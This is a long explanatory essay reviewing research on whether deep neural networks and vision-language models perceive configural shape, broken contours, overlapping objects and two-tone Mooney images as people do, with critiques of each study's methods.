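Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training can greatly increase the number of shape answers without making a network much more sensitive to arrangement. They altered photographs and measured how similar a network's internal activity remained. Moving, turning or resizing a photograph preserves the object's shape, but cutting it into squares and shuffling them destroys the shape. Their index is the difference between the two similarities:

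configural shape index = similarity after moving, turning or resizing − similarity after shuffling

Training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of other images raised its share of shape answers on cue-conflict pictures from 21% to 81%. Its score on the index rose only from 0.242 to 0.250, where a perfect network would score 1.

The index is a rough measure because a network also scores lower if its activity changes when the whole picture is rotated, which does not show how it treats the parts. A more direct test is to keep the parts, change their arrangement and have the network identify the object.

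### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

In the 2018 study *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues scrambled the parts of silhouettes that convolutional networks had classified correctly, leaving many of the local edges intact. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks mostly kept the same labels.

The researchers also tried the opposite, keeping the overall shape but cutting tiny sawlike teeth into its edge. People could still name the objects, but the networks' accuracy fell below chance. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes a later experiment in which networks that had learned to tell squares from circles classified a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curves. These networks had evidently learned to rely on curved edges and corners instead of the overall figure.

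Scrambling the parts also separates them, so people may have done badly partly because the result no longer looked like a single object. Baker and Elder (2022) made a subtler change by cutting animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipping the lower half from left to right, and rejoining the halves. A bear's legs would still look like a bear's legs, but they would face the wrong way for its head. Baker's (2022) dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, covers whole silhouettes, fragmented ones, and these rejoined ones, which are called "Frankenstein" silhouettes.

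An observer who relies on the whole animal should do worse on the Frankenstein silhouettes than on the originals, while one who relies on local outline should do about equally well on both. Elder concluded that deep convolutional networks don't use configural shape as people do, according to YFile, York University's news site.

But a network that keeps its answer may still have detected the change. If the only options are names of animals, "bear" is the most sensible answer to a bear with its legs on backwards. The scrambling experiments therefore show that convolutional networks didn't need the normal arrangement to reach their answers, but not that they were unable to detect it. Testing that requires a task in which the rearranged object has a different correct answer from the original.

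### Two animals from the same pieces

A visual anagram is a picture that turns into a different picture when its pieces are rearranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made 72 pairs of these. In one pair, the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are the same, a network can't tell the two pictures apart by the contents of any single piece. The method also works for symmetrical animals, whose silhouettes stay the same when one half is flipped.

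The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model estimated how to make the picture look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program moved the second estimate back into the first arrangement and combined the two, so the pieces gradually came to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the pictures had a black paint texture on a grey background.

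A network earns a point only if it names both animals in a pair:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs

There were nine possible animals, so random guessing would get both right in 1 of 81 pairs, or about 1.2%. A network that responds only to the pieces and ignores their order gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair. It could be right about one animal in every pair, for an accuracy of 50%, and still have a configural shape score of zero. A network with the same accuracy would score about 25% if getting one picture in a pair right made it no more or less likely to get the other right.

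Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. These are some of the results:

| Network | What it learned from | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (G/14) | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (B/14) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with category labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 16.7% |
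| BagNet-33 | Images with category labels | 5.5% |

The highest-scoring networks approached the human score. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise, and then picked one of nine icons. They had much longer to look than the 40 milliseconds at which people and classifiers did about equally well on rotated objects, but they might have done better with even more time.

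Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't fully explain the differences between networks. SigLIP and the ViT in the table have similar architectures and got 75.0% and 76.4% of ImageNet photographs right, yet SigLIP recognised both animals more than three times as often as the ViT. The scores are also stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between the original scores and those from a repeat of the test with 1,440 pairs.

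Training methods that discourage reliance on texture again made little difference. Across all the networks, the correlation between the configural shape score and a measure of shape preference was 0.64. The configural score was better than shape preference at predicting how well a network recognised noisy pictures (a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.62) and how much it relied on the object rather than the background (0.76 compared with 0.32). Stronger networks may simply do better on all these tests, so the correlations don't prove that sensitivity to arrangement improves the other abilities.

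### Could a network solve the anagrams some other way?

Some networks could have scored badly because the painted pictures looked unlike their training photographs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks could recognise individual anagram pictures. This only partly answers the objection, because a network could recognise some of the pictures even if the painted style lowered its accuracy.

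The comparison of the networks' internal activity is more convincing because it doesn't depend on naming the animals. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two wolves made from different pieces, right up to the final layer. EVA-CLIP started out the same way, but by its last layers the two wolves produced more similar activity, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. ResNet-50 seems to have kept responding to the pieces, while EVA-CLIP came to respond to the animal.

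A network might also recognise the elephant just from the new patterns that form where the edges of the moved pieces meet, without using the rest of the image. To check this, the researchers tested three BagNets, versions of ResNet that respond only to small areas of an image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The BagNet with the largest areas classified 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so small details are often enough to classify a photograph. On the anagrams, the three BagNets recognised both animals in only one to four of the 72 pairs.

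So small details at the seams are probably not enough. But each anagram piece was 64 pixels wide, and even the best BagNet could process only about half that width at a time. No BagNet could process a larger feature as a whole, such as an elephant's face spread across four adjoining pieces, but EVA-CLIP easily could. A network that relied on the face would have to combine neighbouring pieces, but it wouldn't need to use the position of the legs. Retesting the networks with the face covered would show how much of the animal they use. People should take the same test, since they might also rely on the face.

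### What happens without long-range attention?

Doshi and colleagues then looked at how the successful networks combine the pieces. A vision transformer such as DINOv2 divides an image into small patches. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch take in information from the others. The version of DINOv2 they examined uses a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide.

The researchers restricted this exchange in one part of the network at a time, without retraining it. When each patch could take in information only from patches within one or two steps, DINOv2's configural shape score fell sharply, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could use only patches farther away than that. The same restrictions disrupted the ordinary ViT less, as expected if it relied less on distant information.

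This is good evidence that DINOv2 needs more than local information to solve the anagrams, because the researchers changed the network directly instead of just comparing different networks. But "long-range" overstates the distance involved. Two patches cover 28 pixels, an eighth of the picture's width, so a patch in the middle of an anagram piece could draw on little outside that piece. The drop shows that DINOv2 has to connect one piece with another, but not that it has to connect parts as far apart as an elephant's trunk and tail.

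The networks must also keep track of where each patch came from. Doshi, Fel and colleagues reported in *When Models See Wholes* (2026) that high-scoring networks keep information about position intact into their deeper layers, while the description of each patch changes to reflect its surroundings. A patch of dark paint might first be represented as just a curved edge and later as part of an ear, because of what lies next to it.

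### Objects made of dots

In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) used point clouds to test sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged. A point cloud is a set of dots spread over an object's surface, with no shading, texture or continuous outline. People watched each one rotate for three seconds and, in the first experiment, chose the object's name from ten options, including chair, lamp and piano.

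The researchers compared people with two networks trained on 9,843 digital objects. DGCNN is a convolutional network that compares each dot with others that have similar features. Point Transformer compares dots that are close together in space, and repeatedly reduces the number of dots so that each remaining one summarises a larger region. Both networks received the dots' three-dimensional positions, whereas people had to work out depth from the motion.

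First, Fu and colleagues removed some of the dots. With 20% of them left, people identified 86.4% of upright objects correctly, compared with 87.1% for Point Transformer and 48.6% for DGCNN. People did better than both networks on upside-down objects, which the networks had not been trained on.

Next, the researchers made the surfaces blocky, as if the objects were built from Lego. When the blocks doubled to their largest size, people's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 66.8% and DGCNN's from 95.7% to 74.3%. Fu and colleagues call DGCNN brittle here because its accuracy had been steady with smaller blocks and then dropped suddenly. But DGCNN was more accurate than people at both sizes, and its drop was only about four percentage points larger.

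Neither of these changes altered the arrangement of the parts. For the third experiment, the researchers divided airplanes, cars, chairs, lamps and tables into parts and moved the parts to random positions. They kept only scrambled objects to which one of the networks gave the same label as before. That network's accuracy on its own set therefore shows nothing about how scrambling affects it, but people and the other network can be compared:

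| Observer | Scrambled objects chosen using DGCNN | Scrambled objects chosen using Point Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| DGCNN | Used to choose the objects | 74% |
| Point Transformer | 64% | Used to choose the objects |

People had recognised 97.5% of the intact objects, so scrambling made them considerably less accurate. On the same scrambled objects, DGCNN did almost exactly as well as people, and Point Transformer did slightly worse. The arrangement of parts therefore affected both networks. They might have done worse on a random set of scrambled objects, because this selection left out those that one network had already misidentified.

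Fu and colleagues argue that Point Transformer relies more on overall shape, because it scored 64% on DGCNN's scrambled objects while DGCNN scored 74% on Point Transformer's. This evidence is weak because each set had only 50 objects, so the difference amounts to five objects. People also found Point Transformer's set about five points easier, which could account for half of the difference.

People still recognised at least 70% of objects whose parts were in random places, so they don't depend entirely on arrangement. Their accuracy fell by only about 11 percentage points for airplanes, but from 95.4% to 44.7% for tables in the DGCNN set. This is probably because a wing is a strong clue to an airplane wherever it is, while a flat board and four sticks could belong to many things unless they are arranged as a table.

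The researchers traced much of Point Transformer's success with sparse dots to the steps that reduce the number of dots it processes. Removing its attention mechanism lowered its accuracy only slightly. Adding these steps to DGCNN raised that network's accuracy from 48.6% to 82.9% with 20% of the dots. Across the three experiments, it also raised the correlation between DGCNN's results and people's from 0.53 to 0.68. But fourteen of the conditions in that comparison varied the number of dots or turned the object upside down, so the result is better evidence about coping with missing dots than about noticing how parts are arranged.

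### Do networks in general miss the arrangement?

The evidence that networks notice how parts are arranged comes largely from older convolutional networks. The 2018 study of scrambled silhouettes and the 2022 study of Frankenstein silhouettes both tested this kind of network. In the 2024 study of shuffled photographs, 85 of the 92 networks were convolutional.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* extends the case beyond the parts of an object to other kinds of relations, but the only networks it tested were AlexNet and ResNet-50. In one experiment, the networks had to classify two unfamiliar outlines as the same or different. With only its last layer retrained, AlexNet was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the networks more fully helped with some relations, but the improvement carried over poorly to new shapes. For example,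 the networks learned to tell which of two polygons had more sides when the polygons had three to five sides, but did no better than chance with six to ten. People learned all the relations from a few examples and easily applied them to new shapes.

These experiments are strong evidence about AlexNet and ResNet-50, but they can't show what DINOv2 or SigLIP would do. The anagram results contradict the claim that neural networks in general are blind to configural shape. Calling even convolutional networks totally blind to it is too strong, because ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 12 of the 72 pairs, when guessing would have produced about one.

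Some kinds of network miss most of the arrangement, and these include transformers as well as convolutional networks. The ordinary ViT, a transformer, did only slightly better than ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Training on category labels doesn't always lead to such a low score, however. Doshi and colleagues tested other versions of the same label-trained ViT that keep track of position differently. The original learns a separate code for each place in the image, and scored 23.6%. Versions that encode the distance and direction between patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, and most of these scores were closer to DINOv2's than to the original ViT's.

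## Can networks join broken outlines and separate overlapping shapes?

Most image classifiers fail when an object's outline is broken into fragments, but a few very large networks do almost as well as people. Overlapping shapes have been a bigger problem for vision-language models. Three models from 2024 could name letters printed side by side as well as people, but they made many more mistakes when the same letters overlapped. By late 2026, the best models answered most simple questions about pictures correctly, but they still repeatedly made mistakes on overlapping and partly hidden objects.

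In the visual anagrams, every piece of the animal was intact. With a broken outline, the viewer must work out which fragments belong together before there are any parts to arrange.

### How people join fragments

People can usually recognise a drawing of a frying pan even when most of its outline has been rubbed out, leaving only short, separate lines. Psychologists explain this with rules of grouping. The rule of proximity is that people join lines that are close together, such as neighbouring lines on the rim. The rule of good continuation is that they join lines that lie on the same smooth curve. This matters where the handle meets the rim, because the nearest line may belong to the handle while the rim curves on past it. The rule of closure is that people tend to see lines that surround an area as the edge of a single shape, so the broken rim looks like one round object.

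Contour integration, which links separate fragments into one outline, depends heavily on good continuation, meaning that the fragments lie on a smooth curve. On the rim of a round pan marked like a clock face, a short line at 12 o'clock is horizontal, and one at 1 o'clock slopes down by 30 degrees. A straight line between these two positions would slope down by 15 degrees, so each fragment is tilted 15 degrees from it, in opposite directions. The arc of a circle can pass smoothly through both fragments only if these two tilts are equal and opposite. If the fragment at 1 o'clock were turned to point at the centre of the pan, it would be just as close to its neighbour but would no longer continue the curve.

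*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people detect broken outlines much more easily when the fragments line up. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, also respond strongly to aligned fragments.

A network can learn a grouping rule for one kind of picture but fail to apply it to others. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on closed and open outlines made of line segments. It did well on pictures like those in its training set, but Lonnqvist and colleagues describe its failure to generalise as catastrophic.

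### Fifty people and 1,038 networks

Lonnqvist and colleagues ran the largest comparison of people and networks on fragmented objects. They took photographs of 48 objects, four from each of 12 categories, including bananas, boots, pans and sewing machines. A program then replaced each object's contours with small separate elements. The fullest version had as many elements as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% as many.

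Twenty-five people saw elements that were short line segments following the direction of the contour, and another 25 saw spots with no direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and people then chose one of the 12 categories. Someone guessing at random would be right 8.3% of the time.

The researchers tested 621 image classifiers by translating their ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. They also tested all 1,038 networks using a probe trained on 120 other fragmented pictures with the same density of elements.

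People's accuracy rose steadily with the number of elements:

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(percentage of elements) − 0.51

By this formula, people gained about 20 percentage points each time the number of elements doubled. The researchers fitted similar formulas to the pre-trained networks, which gained about 6 points per doubling with a probe and 3 without one. The formulas give these approximate scores:

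| Observer | 12% of elements | 35% of elements | 100% of elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks with a probe | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Image classifiers using their own labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |

Most classifiers using their own labels therefore performed close to chance, even on the most complete fragmented pictures. They did well on the original photographs, and most also did well on unbroken contours, so breaking up the contours caused most of the drop in accuracy.

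The networks with probes did about as well as people on the sparsest pictures, but each probe had practised on fragmented pictures of the same 12 categories, while people had practised on other categories. On the fuller pictures, people had the advantage of having already seen sparser versions of the same objects. To check whether this helped, the researchers showed ten new people only the fullest fragmented version, along with the unbroken contours and the photographs. These people did about as well as the original group. With only five people for each type of element, the check can't rule out a small benefit, but repetition is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

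Some networks did much better than average. Across all the conditions, including unbroken contours and colour photographs, people averaged 59% and the best network with a probe scored 55%. GPT-4o, which Lonnqvist and colleagues tested separately, came close to human accuracy without any practice pictures. So at least some neural networks can recognise fragmented objects.

Networks trained on more images did better. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the size of the training set, compared with 0.33 with the amount of computation a network used per image. The most successful networks had trained on billions of images. However, the researchers had trained about half of the networks themselves, some on only about 500 images. A network with so little training will be bad at recognising almost anything, so part of the correlation probably reflects general ability rather than skill at joining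 fragments.

### Do the networks really join the fragments?

Recognising a fragmented banana doesn't prove that an observer has joined up its outline. A few curved marks in roughly the right places might be enough to choose "banana" from a list of 12. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore compared the pictures made of line segments with those made of spots:

integration bias = accuracy with segments − accuracy with spots

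If a network gets 60% right with segments and 50% with spots, its integration bias is 10 percentage points. Segments show the contour's direction, so an observer who links fragments along a curve should do better with segments than with spots.

People did much better with segments, by nearly two standard deviations (Cohen's d of 1.96). Networks also did better with segments, by 1.55 standard deviations when they had a probe and 0.84 when they used their own labels. This advantage, called integration bias, was larger in networks trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59), and networks with a larger bias were also more accurate overall. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that the networks fail mainly because they can't integrate contours, and that networks can learn to do so from enough data.

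There is a simpler explanation for some of this. Each segment contains information that a spot lacks. For example, the segments of a shovel's long handle mostly point the same way, while those of a bowl point in many directions. A network could use this mix of directions without joining the segments. Also, a network that is close to guessing on both kinds of picture can't have a large integration bias, so bias and accuracy would tend to rise together whatever the cause.

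A better control would keep all the segments in place but shuffle their directions. The mix of directions would stay the same, but neighbouring segments would no longer line up. A network that links fragments should do much worse on these images, while one that uses only the mix of directions should do about as well.

The same research group was more cautious in a later paper, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026). They write that the networks show humanlike contour integration only at coarse scales, and that it seems independent of how well the networks recognise objects overall. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, which found a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and accuracy on ImageNet photographs in 50 of the networks. Herzog and colleagues also ask whether people might use separate processes to recognise contours and objects.

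### Tests designed for patients

Neurologists test whether people who have trouble seeing after brain damage can still compare lines, separate overlapping shapes or name objects. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave such tests to vision-language models and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their main finding, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), was that the models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at seemingly simpler tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines.

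The researchers used 51 tests, 29 from clinical batteries and 22 based on psychology experiments. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. They compared the models with published scores from healthy adults on 24 of the tests, and collected new scores from 60 people online for the other 27.

Clinicians usually consider patients impaired on a test if they score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests for which the researchers could calculate this, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. The models had very similar strengths and weaknesses. Average accuracy across all the tests and models was 69.5%, but this figure doesn't mean much by itself because chance levels varied too much between tests.

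A few mistakes can put a model below the clinical threshold on some easy tests, because healthy adults get nearly everything right and their scores vary little. Several of the tests had only five questions, so each mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points. The number of impaired scores therefore shows how widespread the problems were, but not how severe.

### Good at naming, bad at overlap

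The tests with overlapping letters give the clearest evidence of a specific weakness. In one version, a model had to name three letters printed side by side. In the other, the same three letters partly overlapped. An answer scored a point only if it named all three. A similar pair of tests used simple shapes such as triangles, squares and hexagons. The models matched people on separate letters and shapes, but their accuracy fell considerably on overlapping ones, so the overlap itself must have caused the difficulty.

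The same contrast appeared across the whole battery of tests. The models named intact outlines and silhouettes as well as people did, or better. Tangtartharakul and Storrs expressed each score relative to people's, with zero meaning equal accuracy. On this scale, the models averaged 0.70 lower on tests of overlap and hidden parts than on straightforward naming, and 0.46 lower on judgements of simple features such as length, size and angle.

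The models also did well at matching objects across views. In two of the clinical tests, they had to match an object to a second picture that showed it foreshortened or with its most distinctive features hidden. In another test, they had to pick the same object turned by up to 90 degrees over a different object of the same kind seen from the original angle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 62.5% when choosing names for rotated objects, but the matching tests used less extreme views and didn't require a name. The advantage for matching views is less certain than the one for naming, because the matching scores did not differ significantly from the models' scores on the tests that were hard for them.

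All three models scored below chance on two tests, one with hidden contours and one with partly covered shapes, but neither result is as bad as it sounds. The hidden-contour test had five questions with three options each, so a score below chance means at most one correct answer. Someone guessing at random would do that badly 46% of the time, so although the models failed the test, there is little evidence that they did worse than guessing.

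The instructions may not have helped. The study's methods section lists a single prompt for the whole battery of tests, including the hidden-contour test. The prompt instructs the model to find a line drawing embedded in one of the options, which suits only some of the tests.

In the test with partly covered shapes, the target picture might show a square covering part of a circle. One option showed both shapes whole and apart, and the other showed the circle with a notch where the square had covered it. People tend to find the whole shapes more similar to the target because they see the circle as continuing behind the square. The models usually chose the notched circle, which shows that they didn't treat the hidden part as people do. That isn't exactly a mistake, because the prompt asked which option most closely resembled the target, and the notched circle matches the visible part of the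 original.

According to the University of Auckland, a doctor would probably diagnose visual form agnosia, a difficulty interpreting shapes and patterns, in a person with these results. Patients with this condition usually have trouble recognising objects too. Like the models, a few reported patients could recognise real objects but struggled with geometric or overlapping shapes. Storrs calls this pattern incredibly rare.

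However, the same version of GPT-4o came close to people on Lonnqvist and colleagues' fragmented objects, probably because the objects were familiar and it had a list of 12 possible names. It could use what it knew about bananas, for example, to interpret a few fragments, but such knowledge doesn't help it match the outline of an unfamiliar blob. The clinical study also included familiar objects drawn with dotted or broken outlines, without a list of names. It grouped them with other tests of unusual outlines and textures, and the models did significantly worse on this group than on straightforward naming. GPT-4o's success therefore shows that it can recognise some fragmented objects, but not that it joins fragments as people do.

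### Following lines through a tangle

More recent VLMs still had serious trouble with crossing lines. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 388 questions of the kinds young children can answer, drawing on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%.

Some of the questions required the viewer to follow a line, match a shape to its shadow or deal with overlaid patterns:

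| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Finding what each line connects | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Overlaid patterns | 100% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Matching a shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% | 2.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

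Each type had only about 18 questions on average, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The gap between people and models is much too large to be explained that way.

One picture showed tangled lines leading from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each route, but it sent the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's. Chen and colleagues think it switched from one line to another where they crossed. People can avoid this by using the principle of good continuation, which is that a line normally leaves a crossing in the same direction as it entered.

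The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children. Three-year-olds scored about 40% and six-year-olds about 65%, compared with about 45% for Gemini and about 20% for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The comparison with a particular age is rough because the test was short and all the children came from one school population.

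### How reliable are the best models now?

The models in BabyVision are several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models in November 2026 on 544 simple questions, 58% of which included images. The questions came in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

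The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure.

The two figures are close because GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong on nearly every try. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Other models were less predictable. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

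Humanity's First Exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried one question from each group, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers kept only the groups whose question at least three of the four solved, and 90.8% of the answers to those questions were right. Nobody measured whether a person would give the same answer again. If people made random mistakes at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

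The choice of questions also favoured people over the models, because each question was one that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The scores may therefore understate how well current models do on simple questions in general.

Problems with vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). In 16% of the wrong answers, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as a key in a bunch. These percentages come from a language model that sorted the errors, but a second model produced a similar figure for the share that involved vision.

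The 73% figure comes mostly from weaker models. The five best models produced only about 9% of the failed answers, so their errors could have a different mix of causes. Even so, the best models differed more on vision than on the other kinds of question. On the strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision questions and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models have consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined whether models made fewer mistakes in an agent loop, which lets them take several steps before answering. Misidentifications of objects or people fell from 181 to 147, but models mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in three-dimensional space almost as often as before (101 cases, compared with 102).

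### Do the models encode shapes that they can't describe?

Some researchers think a VLM's image encoder captures shapes well enough, but the language model, which writes the answer, fails to use that information. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite a 2025 study of open models by Huang and colleagues that reached this conclusion about comparisons of length and angle. The turntable experiment by Wang, Cai and colleagues also supports it, because a small decoder could estimate an object's rotation from the encoder's output better than the full model could.

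In a related explanation of the BabyVision results, Chen and colleagues argue that models turn a picture into something like a verbal description before reasoning about it. This works for "a red car on a road", but according to The Decoder, words can't capture the exact curve of a boundary. A model that describes a winding line as "left, then down, then right" could easily confuse it with another line where the two cross.

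This can't explain all the failures. The image classifiers that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested have no language model, yet most failed on fragmented objects. Probes raised average accuracy on the most complete fragmented pictures from about 15% to 44%, so the networks had encoded more than their own labels showed, but people scored about 83%. The probes were trained on only 120 pictures and may have missed some of what the networks had encoded, though there is no evidence that recovering it would close the rest of the gap.

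The models' errors on overlapping letters are also hard to explain as a failure to put visual information into words. Letters have simple names, and the models named the same letters correctly when they were apart. Either the encoder mixed up the overlapping strokes, or the language model couldn't work out which strokes belonged to which letter.

Chen and colleagues also asked three image generators to draw their answers instead of writing them. The best one solved 18.3% of the 280 questions in this version of the test. None of them solved any of the mazes or correctly connected any of the tangled lines. This suggests that removing the need for a written answer isn't enough. However, these weren't the same models that answered in text, and drawing an accurate path through a maze is itself difficult.

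The effect of longer reasoning also doesn't show whether the encoder loses the necessary details or the language model can't use them, since either problem would limit the gains on vision questions. In Humanity's First Exam, more reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning generally helped much less with vision than with text.

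The overlapping letters would be a good test of the two explanations. Researchers could train a probe to name the letters from the features in an open VLM's image encoder, then test it on new combinations of letters. If the probe succeeded where the full model failed, the problem would be in the language model. If both failed, the encoder would be the more likely cause, provided the same kind of probe could read the letters when they didn't overlap.

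## How do people come to see the hidden dalmatian, and what do networks make of such images?

Most people need a hint or a long look to find the hidden dalmatian, but once they find it, they keep seeing it. Older neural networks are poor at recognising what such pictures show. When researchers turned photographs of celebrities' faces into black and white patches, people named 76% of them correctly, while two image classifiers from the 2010s averaged 38%.

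A two-tone image, also called a Mooney image, contains only pure black and white. It poses a different problem from a fragmented drawing, in which every line lies on the object's contour. In the dalmatian picture, most edges come from spots, shadows and the ground, and much of the dog's outline is missing.

### Where the picture came from

The familiar blotchy version comes from *The Intelligent Eye*, a 1970 book by the British psychologist Richard Gregory, and Bach credits the photograph to Ronald C. James. Eden (2019), in *Sometimes, there is an objective truth*, traced the photograph to a 1965 issue of *Life*, where the dog is easy to see. As far as Eden could tell, the blotchy version first appeared in Gregory's book, so the puzzle probably dates from 1970, though the photograph is older.

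Eden looked into the picture because a seminar leader had used it to teach a lesson about groupthink. After the audience had convinced themselves they saw a dog, the leader wrongly said there was no dog, only random dots. In Gregory and Thomas's interview, *Today's Neuroscience, Tomorrow's History*, Gregory calls the picture "an actual photograph" of a dalmatian among pebbles on a beach.

Other accounts put the dog somewhere else. *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, for example, refers to a dalmatian in the snow. Gregory is the better authority because he published the picture, but nobody can settle the matter by looking at the two-tone version, because pale pebbles and snow both turn white in it.

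### How to make a two-tone image

In 1957, the psychologist Craig Mooney made his two-tone images by hand, colouring each region of a picture black or white. Researchers now usually use a computer. Reining and Wallis (2024), in *A psychophysical evaluation of techniques for Mooney image generation*, describe the usual steps:

1. Convert the photograph to grey, so that each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
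2. Blur it, by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.
3. Choose a threshold. Every pixel brighter than the threshold becomes white, and the rest become black.

Suppose the threshold is 128 and a photograph of a dalmatian contains these four areas:

| Area | Brightness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit ground | 200 | White |
| The dog's flank | 180 | White |
| A spot on the flank | 30 | Black |
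| Ground in shadow | 90 | Black |

The flank and the sunlit ground both turn white, so the part of the dog's outline between them vanishes. A spot on the flank turns black and creates a sharp edge where the dog has no boundary. If a spot near the belly touches the shadow underneath, the two merge into one black patch that is partly dog and partly ground.

Blurring an image before applying the threshold removes small details that would otherwise be exaggerated. Without blurring, a dark pebble one pixel wide, with a brightness of 90, would become a black speck. If the pixels on either side have a brightness of 200, averaging the three gives about 163, so the pebble turns white and disappears. Heavier blurring also rounds off corners and shifts the edges of larger patches.

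With a threshold of 190 instead, the flank would turn black while the sunlit ground stayed white, so this part of the outline would reappear. The spots would disappear, because they and the flank would both be black.

### How can anyone see the dog without its outline?

Futility Closet's *Lost and Found* describes a puzzle about the missing outline, taken from the philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes. People can't find a dog-shaped outline in the picture until they see the dog, so if they needed the outline to see the dog, they would never see it.

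People may start from something other than the outline. In *Bottom-up clues in target finding*, Van Tonder and Ejima (2000) asked people what they saw in the dalmatian picture. At first, 75% found a bulging body that overlapped the dog's, but nearly all of them gave it the wrong head and limbs.

The shapes of the blotches may suggest the bulge of the dog's body. A round spot looks round in the middle of the flank, which faces the viewer, but looks like a narrow oval nearer the belly, where the skin curves away. A viewer could therefore detect a curved surface from how the spots change shape, without first finding its edges. Van Tonder and Ejima calculated two measures of this compression and distortion, and both had significant values where the dog is.

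They also randomly rotated the blotches in the areas where their calculations had found these clues. The share of people who reported a bulging body then fell from 75% to 45%, which suggests that the directions of the blotches matter. But nearly half still reported one, so some of the original reports may have come from other clues or from a willingness to find something in any set of blotches.

Van Tonder and Ejima conclude that psychologists have overstated the role of top-down processing, the use of knowledge or expectations to interpret an image. Their survey was informal, and it supports a more limited conclusion. The blotches can draw people's attention to the right place and suggest a solid body there, but most people evidently can't tell from them that the body is a dog's.

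People may next guess what the picture shows and test that guess against it, as in analysis by synthesis. If they guess a dalmatian with its nose to the ground, there should be a head at one end of the body and legs underneath. A black patch that meant nothing before can now be an ear. On this account, viewers fill in the missing outline from their knowledge of dogs, which would explain why they see the outline only when they see the dog.

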